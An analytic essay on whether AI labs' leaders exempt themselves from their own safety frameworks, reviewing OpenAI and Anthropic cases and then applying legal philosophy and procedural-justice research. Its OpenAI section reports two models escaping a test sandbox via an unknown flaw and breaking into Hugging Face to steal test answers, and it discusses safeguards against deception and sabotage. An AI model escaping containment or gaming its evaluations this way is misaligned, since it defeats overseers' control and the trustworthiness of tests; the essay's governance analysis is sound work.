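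Neither the Post nor Fortune identifies a minimum testing period that OpenAI violated. Unless there was one, the leaders were making a decision the rules left to them, which is not self-exemption even if they made it badly. The case shows how a lab can weaken a check without breaking any rule. If a framework requires a test but sets no minimum time for it, whoever picks the launch date also decides how thorough the test will be.

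OpenAI did not itself disclose the rush. After the Post asked about it, Held said the company had committed to giving the process more time in future. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (April 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. That is hard to reconcile with Held's promise, but the promise as reported did not specify a number of days, so it would be difficult to prove that OpenAI broke it.

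### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Altman announced it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, California's AI safety law. At that level, the framework requires extra safeguards intended to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

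OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguards. According to the safety report it published with the model, they apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. But OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that the company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

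Critics attacked both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could hardly be sure that this one lacked that ability. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

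That last argument is the most useful for telling an interpretation from an exemption. Every rule needs interpreting, and OpenAI's framework gives that job to its advisory group and its leaders. But an interpretation is more credible if the company adopted it before it had a model that depended on it, and OpenAI published this one in the launch documents of the first model it applied to. Both sides largely agree on the facts. If OpenAI read the framework correctly, its leaders made a decision the framework assigned to them and explained it in public, but if the critics did, the company broke its rule and nobody has enforced it. The California attorney general's office could test the question in court, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

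The Midas Project's second complaint, made in September, has a stronger legal basis. By then, OpenAI had published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53. In it, the company commits to assessing each new model in four areas (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company's safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September mentioned no tiers.

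OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices meet the legal requirements. It had assessed all these models under the *Preparedness Framework*. But as the Midas Project notes, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, a danger that the escape of OpenAI's own models had just demonstrated. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally and left them out of its reports. An investigator could find out by asking for the four tiers and the dates when staff assigned them. If they do not exist, OpenAI has broken a commitment it wrote itself, again without enforcement. Nobody has publicly identified a leader who decided to leave the tiers out.

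### Did OpenAI pass its own "Critical" line?

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped a locked-down test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Within days several AI safety experts argued that the models had crossed the line at which OpenAI had promised to stop developing them.

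According to Nolan's July 2026 article on the break-in, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models met the definition, since they had worked alone over a weekend, tried different ways in and chained several unknown flaws together. Calvin thought the unreleased model seemed to meet it too. But Johnston also said OpenAI's best defence was that the rule refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the models may not have found the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

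OpenAI did not use that defence or any other. When Fortune asked whether the models had reached Critical, the company replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. That could have been reasonable caution in the first week. But the duty to halt applies once a model reaches the threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was obeying the rule while it was still deciding whether its models had reached Critical.

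The break-in also weakened OpenAI's February defence that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the extra safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident reportedly operated on their own for days, so that defence would not apply to them, and Johnston asked where their safeguards were. This does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

OpenAI's next decisions were stricter. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, its next model, and that it was pausing some work on it. It isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, tightened the storage of its weights and began monitoring every run in which the model acted as an agent. Astra work that could not meet these controls had to stop. Constantin (2026) suggests in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical'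 cyber risk* that this may be the first time a leading lab has slowed down because of what its own AI could do. The framework requires a halt only once a model has reached Critical, so OpenAI acted before it had to.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model early that month. From then on, its compliance depended on whether its new safeguards were good enough for that level, and its own leaders made that judgment. Later in September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the grounds that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

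These decisions are evidence that OpenAI's leaders don't ignore the framework whenever it is inconvenient. The leaders delayed one flagship model and withheld another while rivals were competing for the same customers. But the question about July remains open. Constantin reports that OpenAI had rated every model before Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI had deliberately lowered safeguards for the tests in which its models escaped, which helps explain how they got out but has little bearing on how capable they were. If the unreleased model was Astra or an early version of it, OpenAI may have had a Critical model for weeks before it imposed the August controls.

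On the available evidence, the July case is therefore only a possible unenforced breach. The internal test results for the unreleased model, with their dates, would show whether OpenAI's leaders knew they were close to the threshold before the break-in or learned afterwards.

### Anthropic: amendment or exemption?

Anthropic has changed its safety policy more often than it has been accused of breaking it. An amendment is suspicious when the company's leaders already have a model that the old rule would have restricted. Three episodes bear on whether Anthropic's amendments fit that description, and the company's own publications establish the facts of all three.

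#### The shortfalls of October 2024

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, it reviewed its first year under the old version and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests had not been designed to show that models were still a sixfold increase in scale away from a dangerous capability, which was the safety margin the policy set, and Anthropic had relied on rough predictions instead.

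Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. It disclosed them voluntarily, before any law required it to, and no leader appears to have gained anything from them. The breaches were small, and the disclosure counts in the company's favour.

Anthropic's response is more open to question, because in three of the four cases it changed the policy to fit its practice: it lengthened the testing interval, resolved the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks and noted that it could not yet make confident predictions about the safety margin. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, it responded by tracking its own performance more closely. Anthropic had good reasons to revise the policy, since it had written the first rules with little experience and some proved impractical. But a company that regularly revises the rules it misses will always appear to be nearly compliant. An auditor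 should compare each admitted breach with the next version of the policy and ask whether Anthropic would have changed the rule if it had complied.

#### The security standard of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections against theft that it required for its more capable models. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision and published the old and new wording side by side.

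Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. So the company reduced what the standard had to achieve just before first having to meet it. This is the strongest sign of self-exemption in Anthropic's record. It resembles the hypothetical case of leaders who rewrite a requirement the week before their own model would have failed it.

Unlike in that case, Anthropic published the change before the launch and did not restore the old wording afterwards, so the narrower standard applied to later models as well. The change reduced the range of thieves that the safeguards had to stop, but it did not permit anyone to take model weights. Insiders with advanced skills are among the hardest thieves to stop because they already have legitimate access. In October 2024, Anthropic had published plans for ASL-3 that included an insider-threat programme and limits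 on each employee's access, though it described the plans as non-binding. Even if it had carried them out in full, it could still have been unsure that they would stop an expert.

The public record does not show whether Opus 4 would have failed the old standard. If it would have passed, the edit was a badly timed clarification. If Anthropic's security staff had concluded that it would fail, the leaders in effect waived the standard for their own launch and wrote the waiver as a general rule. The security team's assessment from that spring and any papers the board saw would settle the question. On the public evidence, the edit was an amendment, but a borderline one.

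#### The pause commitment in February 2026

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. Besides the danger of stopping while rivals carried on, it gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be vague, because models could pass the quick tests for biological knowledge but no one could show that they were dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, which a report by the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

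Williams and Freund think Anthropic's new policy makes it more likely to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Under the old policy, such a launch would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Now Anthropic can admit in a report that the risk is unacceptable and justify the launch anyway, which they argue will not have the same effect. Other companies copied Anthropic's framework and may copy its retreat. Williams and Freund also suggest that Anthropic could have promised more, such as requiring board approval for any release above a certain level of capability.

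Even so, they came to view the change more favourably, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They argue that amending the commitment openly was more honest than keeping it and relying on the escape clause, which would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that each release added little risk, even when this was untrue.

Anthropic had already widened the escape clause once. The original 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any developer about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who compares only the last two versions will therefore underestimate how much the promise changed. Anthropic published each revision, but few readers would have noticed the earlier one.

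Anthropic said it made the change before it reached the levels where a pause might have been necessary, and no public evidence contradicts this. A less noticed change in version 3.0 concerned a requirement that was closer to taking effect. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a detailed argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold but said ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed the threshold, kept only a much higher one, and turned the required argument into a recommendation for the industry.

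Anthropic appears to have removed a duty just before it fell due, but it was already doing much of the work the old rule would have required. Months earlier, it had promised to write sabotage risk reports for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its conclusion about the threshold. The change removed the obligation to do that work, which would matter if a later model made the argument hard to write.

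### Company promises and personal exemptions

| Case | Who made the decision | Did the company disclose it? | Kind of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Presumably someone at Microsoft | No | Breach that nobody enforced |
| Altman's statements about approvals, from 2022 | Altman, according to Murati and others | No | Attempted undisclosed exception, if Murati is right |
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | Only after press questions | Decision left to leaders |
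| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI, citing its advisory group | Yes, at launch | Disputed: assigned decision or unenforced breach |
| Missing risk tiers, June to September 2026 | Not known | No | Disputed: possible unenforced breach |
| "Critical" line, July 2026 | Not known | The break-in, but not the rating | Disputed: possible unenforced breach |
| Anthropic's shortfalls, October 2024 | Not known | Yes, afterwards | Small breaches, followed by amendments |
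| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Anthropic's leadership | Yes, before the launch | Amendment, borderline because of its timing |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | Anthropic's leadership | Yes, with reasons | Amendment |

None of the nine cases shows a leader personally excused from a rule that bound the staff, such as a ban on taking model weights home. Altman's alleged statement to Murati comes closest because he would have been using his position to bypass a check that his subordinates had to follow, although the exception would have been for a company product rather than his own conduct.

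In four cases, the India test and Anthropic's three episodes, sworn testimony or the company's own publications show that the company changed or departed from a safety promise. Anthropic's two later amendments are the only cases where it is clear that the leaders themselves made the decision. If the critics are right about all three disputed cases at OpenAI, the total rises to seven. In the remaining two cases, no one has identified a rule that the GPT-4o tests broke, and Murati stopped the departure that Altman's statement would have allowed.

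The count of zero offers only limited reassurance. Outsiders can compare a release with a published framework, but only colleagues would know that an executive had ignored an internal security rule, and they have had reasons to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust".

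## When an exception for leaders is justified

The approval process doesn't settle whether an exception is justified, because a leader who exempted herself from a rule may still have been right to depart from it, and a board can follow every procedure and approve an exception that nobody should have had. Judging whether an exception is justified requires arguments for and against treating leaders differently, which legal and political philosophers were working on long before AI labs existed. Most of them had governments in mind, so their arguments need testing before anyone applies them to a company.

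One hypothetical rule can illustrate most of the tests. A lab lets its staff use an unreleased model only through a system that records every prompt and answer, and its security team reads the logs for signs of theft, misuse or dangerous behaviour by the model.

### Must leaders follow the rules they announce?

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that anyone who governs by rules also takes on duties. In the 1960s he set out eight requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) summarises. Rules should be general, public, coherent, clear, stable, practicable and announced in advance, and officials should act in line with them.

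Self-exemption violates the last requirement most directly. Luban quotes Fuller's reason for this requirement in *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*: a government that issues rules assures citizens that these are "the rules that will be applied to your conduct". If the government breaks this bond of reciprocity "finally and completely", citizens no longer have a duty to obey. By analogy, engineers who log every session can expect the chief executive to log hers. But Fuller was describing a total breakdown, so if she leaves one session unlogged, the engineers have grounds to complain but are still far from being allowed to stop logging.

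The philosopher H. L. A. Hart read Fuller's eight requirements as advice on how to get people to obey, and objected that there are also rules for poisoning people effectively. If he was right, an exception that stays secret does no damage, because the staff go on obeying. Fuller answered that rulers who choose general rules over direct orders give up some efficiency out of respect for people's ability to understand and follow rules on their own. On that view, a secret exception wrongs the staff even if it never changes what they do, because the leader relies on their good faith without returning it.

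The harder objection is that a company is not a government. Fuller distinguished law from "managerial direction", in which subordinates share their superior's aims and carry out her orders. As Luban explains, a manager can issue general rules and still depart from them when circumstances require. A restaurant owner who tells the cooks always to plate the fish first can reverse the order on a busy night without wronging anyone. If a safety framework consists of instructions like that, a chief executive who ignores it is only changing how she runs the business.

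The managerial reading seems wrong for most safety commitments, because labs also make them to governments and the public, and California can enforce some of them. Users and regulators don't take orders from a lab's management, and they rely on its framework much as citizens in Fuller's account rely on the law. The managerial reading does fit a rule about how to book computing time well, because nobody outside the lab depends on it.

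Even on the managerial reading, a manager may depart from a directive only when circumstances require it for the aim she shares with her staff. If the logs exist to catch theft and misuse, a chief executive who turns hers off because logging slows her down is not serving that aim, so she has no managerial excuse either. The two readings differ only over departures that do serve the aim, which a manager can make without a prior rule but a lawmaker can make only if a rule announced beforehand allows them.

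### Judging one's own case

The principle that nobody should be the judge in their own case appears in the *Corpus Juris Civilis*, the compilation of Roman law from about 1,500 years ago (Orth, 2023). It applies whether or not the judge is honest. A chief executive who decides whether the logging rule covers her own request stands to gain from one answer, and she may sincerely reach it for bad reasons.

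However, the law does not follow this principle consistently. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls it a "misleading half-truth" because public law often lets officials and institutions judge the extent of their own powers, and sometimes should. Courts are an example. Orth considers an impartial judge essential, but concludes that the court in question has no constitutional authority to disqualify a sitting justice from a case. Presumably that leaves the decision to the justice whose impartiality is in doubt.

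Review has to stop somewhere, or every reviewer would need another reviewer. This is a real problem for a board that must rule on its own directors' conflicts of interest, but a poor excuse for a chief executive to exempt herself, since her board could decide instead. Her excuse is stronger only in an emergency, when waiting for the board would cause harm, or when she controls the board and its approval would mean nothing. Even then, her control of the board is a reason to change the lab's governance so that someone else reviews her, and doesn't justify the exception.

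### Raz and different rules for different jobs

Joseph Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His test is whether a person follows her own reasons better by obeying than by using her own judgment.

It seems reasonable to infer from Raz's test that leaders may sometimes have different rules, because the test applies to each person separately and people's jobs give them different reasons and knowledge. For example, a lab might require two signatures before an engineer changes who can use a model, but let the executive on call cut off all access alone, because waiting for a second signature could delay the response to a disaster.

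The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees with the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, who held that officials and private citizens should be under the same ordinary law. It argues that officials often need extra powers, and that they also need extra restrictions so that others can hold them to account. Officials should perhaps do only what the law expressly allows, while citizens may do whatever it does not forbid. By that reasoning, an executive with emergency control over a model should leave a more detailed record than an engineer does, but leaders who cite their special responsibilities tend to ask for less of a record.

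Raz's test also justifies fewer exemptions for leaders than it seems to. The chief executive may know more about the model than anyone else at the lab, and that weakens a rule's authority over her. But the test compares the rule with the judgment she would actually exercise. If a launch worth billions depends on her decision, or if she finds the rule irritating, her judgment about her own exemption is probably worse than her judgment about the model. So a rule can have more authority over an expert with an interest in the outcome than over a less knowledgeable colleague who has none.

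Secret exceptions raise a further problem because Raz also required that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. If the security team wrongly thinks the logs are complete, it cannot judge whether the logging rule still works, so the exception has damaged the rule's authority even if the missing sessions were innocent. Placani criticises this requirement on three grounds in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Without the requirement, a secret exception would be objectionable on Raz's approach only if it made the rule work less well. A secret exception to logging usually would, because investigators who don't know about a gap in the logs will draw the wrong conclusions.

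Raz's critics doubt that good results are enough. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his main test is inadequate for judging the legitimacy of political authorities. A similar doubt applies to labs. If the public bears the risk of a dangerous release, it may be entitled to an accountable decision as well as a good one. An executive who decides in secret denies the public that accountability, even if the decision is right.

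### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

Suppose the chief executive keeps a copy of an unreleased model's weights on her laptop, against the rules. She learns that an engineer does the same, and she is furious with him. "Who are you to blame me?" he asks. He is challenging what philosophers call her standing to blame him, without denying that he took the weights or that it was wrong.

A person whose actions don't match their words isn't necessarily a hypocrite. As Isserow and Klein point out, people change their minds, and sometimes they are weak. R. Jay Wallace likewise thinks people may blame others for faults they once had, provided they have faced up to their own conduct. A chief executive who took model weights home last year, reported it and accepted the consequences can therefore blame an engineer who takes them home today.

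Wallace's case against the unrepentant executive is based on equality. Everyone has an interest in avoiding other people's condemnation, and morality protects that interest for those who meet its requirements. The executive treats the engineer as having lost this protection through his breach, but treats herself as keeping it after the same breach. In effect, she counts her interests as more important than his.

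Fritz and Miller make a stricter argument on the same basis in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*. A hypocrite makes an unjustified exception of herself because she is disposed to blame others for something but not to blame herself for it. That amounts to rejecting the equality of persons. Everyone's right to blame others rests on that equality, so by rejecting it she forfeits her own right.

In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, Patrick Todd agrees that hypocrites lack standing but is sceptical of both arguments for that conclusion. Wallace holds that blaming someone commits you to examining your own conduct. Todd argues that this commitment is either too strong or too weak. If every act of blame created a duty of self-examination, a perfectly reliable person would violate it if she got annoyed at a friend for forgetting an airport pickup and never thought about her own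 record. If the duty is looser, a hypocrite might not be violating it on any particular occasion.

Todd objects to Fritz and Miller's view of people who blame unevenly. Someone might always answer email promptly, but criticise one colleague for slow replies and never another. By Fritz and Miller's reasoning, this person has rejected equality and can't blame either colleague. Todd thinks the criticised colleague could better complain that the critic has a right to blame both of them but is using it unfairly.

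An executive at a lab might follow every security rule herself, but discipline a junior engineer for taking weights home and forgive a star researcher who did the same. Fritz and Miller's account implies that she has no standing to blame the engineer, while Todd's implies that she has standing but abuses it. Todd's answer is more convincing here, because otherwise anyone who endangered the weights could escape blame by pointing to a favourite who got away with it. The executive should correct the favouritism by disciplining the researcher too.

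Todd himself proposes that standing depends on commitment to the value at stake, which means endorsing the value and being at least somewhat motivated to uphold it. He imagines a shopkeeper who would gladly shoplift but can't get to another shop, and who rages at a thief in his own. He has stolen nothing, yet he seems as badly placed to complain as a shopkeeper who steals. Similarly, an executive who would ignore the security rules if she could get away with it lacks standing even if she has never broken them. Todd admits that he cannot explain why lack of commitment removes standing, and suggests that it may be a basic moral fact.

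Fritz and Miller, in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, address Macalester Bell's objection that hypocrisy could be a moral fault without depriving the hypocrite of standing to blame. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the appeal to equality against three newer objections.

None of these accounts can settle whether an exception was justified. Fritz and Miller hold that a hypocrite makes an *unjustified* exception of herself, so anyone who calls an executive a hypocrite has already assumed that her exception was unjustified. An executive has not denied anyone's equality if she has a good reason for different treatment and would accept that reason for anyone in her position.

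### Can a hypocrite still enforce the rule?

A leader who has lost the standing to blame others for breaking a rule can still have the authority to enforce it. When the chief executive cuts off the engineer's access to the weights, her power comes from her job, and her reason is that someone could steal the copy on his laptop. Both remain true even if she keeps a copy on her own laptop. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Todd discusses, similarly noticed that a compromised critic may still be correct.

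Punishment is more complicated because it often expresses blame. A formal reprimand condemns the engineer, and so does a dismissal if the chief executive announces that the engineer betrayed the company's values. She is badly placed to do either. Isserow and Klein describe hypocrites as people who have undermined their claim to moral authority, meaning a kind of standing within a moral community. A chief executive can lose that standing and keep every power her contract gives her. It is less clear whether the loss should limit how she uses those powers. Philosophers of criminal law still disagree about a similar question, whether a state may hold people responsible for crimes in which it was complicit.

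Whether she was involved in the breach also matters. If she told the engineer to take the weights home, Cohen would say that she cannot condemn him for obeying, even if she has never taken weights home herself. Todd doubts that involvement counts separately, and thinks it matters only if her order reduced the engineer's responsibility or revealed how little she cares about security. Cohen says explicitly that other people may still condemn someone who followed a wrongful order, so the engineer still has to answer to a director or a regulator.

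The case should go instead to an independent director who has kept the rules and can both stop the engineer and blame him. The director should examine the chief executive's laptop in the same inquiry. Letting the engineer off because the chief executive did the same thing would leave two copies of the weights exposed.

### Why the safety rule usually still binds

An engineer who learns that the chief executive keeps model weights on a laptop still has a reason to keep them off his own, because every copy gives a thief another target. If the weights leak and are used to harm people, the harm is no smaller because he was following his boss's example.

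An exception can also weaken a rule without making it useless. If a leader's sessions are missing from the logs, investigators can no longer assume that every misuse of the model appears in them, and someone who broke into her account could go undetected. But investigators can still use the logs to rule out everyone whose sessions are recorded. An engineer deciding whether to comply should therefore ask what the rule still prevents when someone isn't following it.

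It can still be useful for staff to tell an executive, "You don't do it either." Yaure, in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter*, argues that people who challenge someone's standing to blame start a conversation about whether the supposed wrong really is one. If the executive ignores the logging rule because it catches nothing and wastes everyone's time, she should propose an amendment that frees her staff from it too. If she wants them to keep logging, she evidently thinks the rule does some good, and she owes them an explanation of why it would do none in her case.

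### Six questions for a proposed exception

These arguments suggest six questions for anyone who has to approve, audit or report on an exception.

1. Does the reason for the exception follow from the rule's purpose? On Raz's view a good exception should serve the same reasons as the rule. "I'm too busy" fails. So does "everyone trusts me", since the logs exist partly to catch people whom everyone trusts.
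2. Would anyone in the same position get it? Fuller's demand for general rules and the arguments from equality both point this way. The lab should be able to write down the exception as a job and a set of circumstances, without a name. If the leaders would refuse it to a deputy with the same need, it is a personal privilege.
3. Does someone else decide? The reviewer must be able to refuse, and should not owe their job to the applicant. In an emergency a leader may have to act first, but then the review should follow within days.
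4. Is it recorded and disclosed? A record should exist in every case, because without one nobody can check the other answers. Disclosure, which American securities rules already require for waivers of executives' ethics codes, can wait or go to fewer people if publicity would help an attacker.
5. Does it end? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ancient writers accepted that general rules cannot handle some difficult cases, but wanted departures from them kept to a minimum. An exception without an end date is an amendment for one person.
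6. Do other safeguards replace what is lost? If the logs would have caught a theft, something else now has to. This is where the extra restrictions that come with extra powers belong.

The six answers shouldn't be added up, because a request fails if its reason has nothing to do with the rule's purpose, even if an independent board reviews it and keeps excellent minutes. An applicant can often repair a bad answer to one of the other questions, for example by finding a different reviewer or setting an end date. Good answers to all six don't guarantee a good decision, because a reviewer can be independent on paper and still approve whatever the chief executive wants.

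The questions apply only to departures that loosen a safeguard. A chief executive who holds back a model that she could release under her lab's framework has not exempted herself from it.

### One request, three versions

An executive at the lab with the logging rule asks to use the unreleased model without leaving logs. Whether this exception is justified depends on why she asks and what she offers in place of the logs.

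In the first version, she wants the model's help with a reorganisation that will cut jobs on the security team, and she doesn't want the team to read about it. She tells the head of IT, who reports to her, to turn off logging for her account. Her wish for privacy is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with preventing theft or misuse, and she could plan the reorganisation with a model the lab has already released.

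In the second version, a defence agency has asked the lab to find out whether the model can break into a classified system. The executive has the security clearance to see the results, but the people who read the logs do not. The company's general counsel, who also reports to her, approves unlogged access in writing for the length of the project. The executive's reason is much better this time, because the security rules exist to prevent harms like spreading the details of a classified weakness. But her reason supports restricting who reads the log rather than keeping no log, as she has asked.

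In the third version, outside investigators suspect that someone on the security team is selling what he reads in the logs. They want to run sessions that he can't see, and they need someone with access to the model who doesn't work with him. The executive qualifies, and so do several senior engineers. Two independent directors approve fourteen days of access outside the normal system. An investigator sits beside her, and a law firm keeps a full recording. The rest of the board learns of this immediately, and the staff will hear about it when the investigation ends.

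| Question | Private planning | Classified test | Suspected insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reason follow from the rule's purpose? | No | Partly: it supports a restricted log | Yes |
| Would anyone in the same position get it? | No | Yes, anyone with the clearance | Yes, anyone with access who doesn't work with the suspect |
| Does someone else decide? | No | Only in form: the general counsel reports to her | Yes, two independent directors |
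| Is it recorded and disclosed? | No | Recorded, but not disclosed to the board | Yes, to the board at once and to staff later |
| Does it end? | No | When the project does, with no fixed date | After fourteen days |
| Do other safeguards replace the logs? | No | No | Yes, a witness and a full recording |
| Verdict | Refuse | Refuse as proposed, approve if repaired | Approve |

The classified test is the version a careless reviewer would most likely get wrong. It has a respectable reason and a signed approval, but a reviewer who checked only those would let the executive use a dangerous model for months without anyone monitoring it. This is fairly easy to fix. Someone with the right clearance who doesn't report to the executive could keep and read a separate log, and the independent directors could approve the arrangement for three months at a time.

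The verdict on the suspected-insider case would change if the executive had hired the suspect and his guilt would embarrass her, because she would then have an interest in what the sessions revealed. The case for going outside the normal logs would be just as strong, but the directors should ask one of the senior engineers to run the sessions instead.

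## What research on fair procedures predicts for staff compliance

When leaders exempt themselves from a rule, whether staff become less careful about it depends on why they follow rules at work. Knowing whether the exemption is justified is not enough to predict the effect. Much of the relevant research concerns procedural justice, the fairness of how an organisation makes and applies decisions rather than of the results. It suggests that self-exemption would most reduce compliance with rules that staff can ignore without anyone noticing. But researchers disagree about whether fair procedures cause compliance at all.

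### From fair treatment to unobserved rule-following

In Tyler's account, employees see fair procedures as a sign of their standing in the company, so they feel safe identifying with it. Identifying with the company makes them more likely to see its rules and authorities as legitimate and to think its moral values match their own. Either belief gives them a reason to follow the rules when nobody is watching.

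Suppose a lab researcher could skip the last hour of a dangerous-capability test without anyone finding out. If she tests models only because she fears punishment, she will probably stop early. She will probably finish if she thinks the lab is entitled to require the full test, or if she wants to prevent the harm the test is meant to prevent.

Employees judge a company's fairness by how well it makes decisions and how respectfully it treats people, and they learn about both from its formal rules and from their own supervisors. In the studies Tyler reviews, employees typically considered company policies unfair but thought their supervisors used fair procedures to carry them out. So a researcher with a fair manager might still trust her team after she stops trusting the chief executive.

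Tyler briefly applies the theory to bad leadership. He argues that if top managers don't support rule-following, as he thinks happened at the energy company Enron, employees are likely to notice that company policy conflicts with their own values and become less committed to following it. In an article for NYU Stern, he and Steven Blader similarly write that senior managers who ignore ethics codes lose legitimacy. Both claims are inferences from the theory, since neither author had measured what happens when leaders exempt themselves.

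### Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure. Tyler uses a similar list. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, by Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, gives that list in full.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Authorities apply the rule in the same way to different people and at different times |
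| Suppression of bias | They decide on the facts and keep self-interest and favouritism out |
| Accuracy | They use the best information available |
| Correctability | Someone else can hear an appeal and put mistakes right |
| Representation | The people affected can give their side and have it considered |
| Ethicality | The procedure meets ordinary moral standards, including respect for the people involved |

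Self-exemption most directly violates the standards of consistency and impartiality. If a chief executive uses an unreleased model without leaving logs while her staff have to log every session, the lab is applying the rule inconsistently. Because she granted the exception herself, she also had an interest in the decision. An independent board could remove that bias by deciding for her, but staff might still think the rule unfair if nobody else could get the same exception.

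*Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following* (Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues, 2018) describes consistency as not systematically exempting particular people or groups from rules intended to cover them. Rules can therefore differ between jobs and still be consistent. A rule that lets the executive on call shut down a model alone is consistent, because the two-signature requirement was never meant to cover that situation.

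The criteria for fair procedures fit less well when the company as a whole departs from a safety commitment. A chief executive who launches an untested model has applied the rule inconsistently over time, and what she stood to gain from the launch may have biased her. But the employees have not personally been treated worse, which is what most procedural justice research measures. The theory therefore makes a firmer prediction about an executive with unlogged access than about broken release promises, which make up most of the known AI cases.

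### Tyler and Blader's surveys

In 2005 Tyler and Blader published two studies of why employees follow rules. They compared "command-and-control", in which the employer watches staff and rewards or punishes them, with "self-regulation", in which staff follow rules because they find them legitimate and share the company's values. Tyler argues that fair procedures produce these beliefs, and that the beliefs lead staff to follow rules. The two studies test the second claim. For the first, Tyler relies on other research, including an earlier workplace study with Blader.

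The questionnaire covered three kinds of behaviour and the possible reasons for it.

| Measure | What employees answered |
|---|---|
| Compliance | How often they follow their supervisor's policies |
| Deference | How often they follow policies when nobody will know whether they did |
| Rule-breaking | How often they neglect work rules or their supervisor's instructions |
| Legitimacy | Whether they agree that "disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified" |
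| Shared values | Whether their own values are very similar to the company's |
| Risk of detection | How much attention their supervisor pays to whether they follow the rules |
| Cost of detection | How much it would hurt them to be caught breaking a rule |

The first study surveyed 540 employees at one division of a multinational bank. On average they were 42 years old, had worked there for 13 years and earned $84,000. Self-regulation predicted their rule-following better than command-and-control did.

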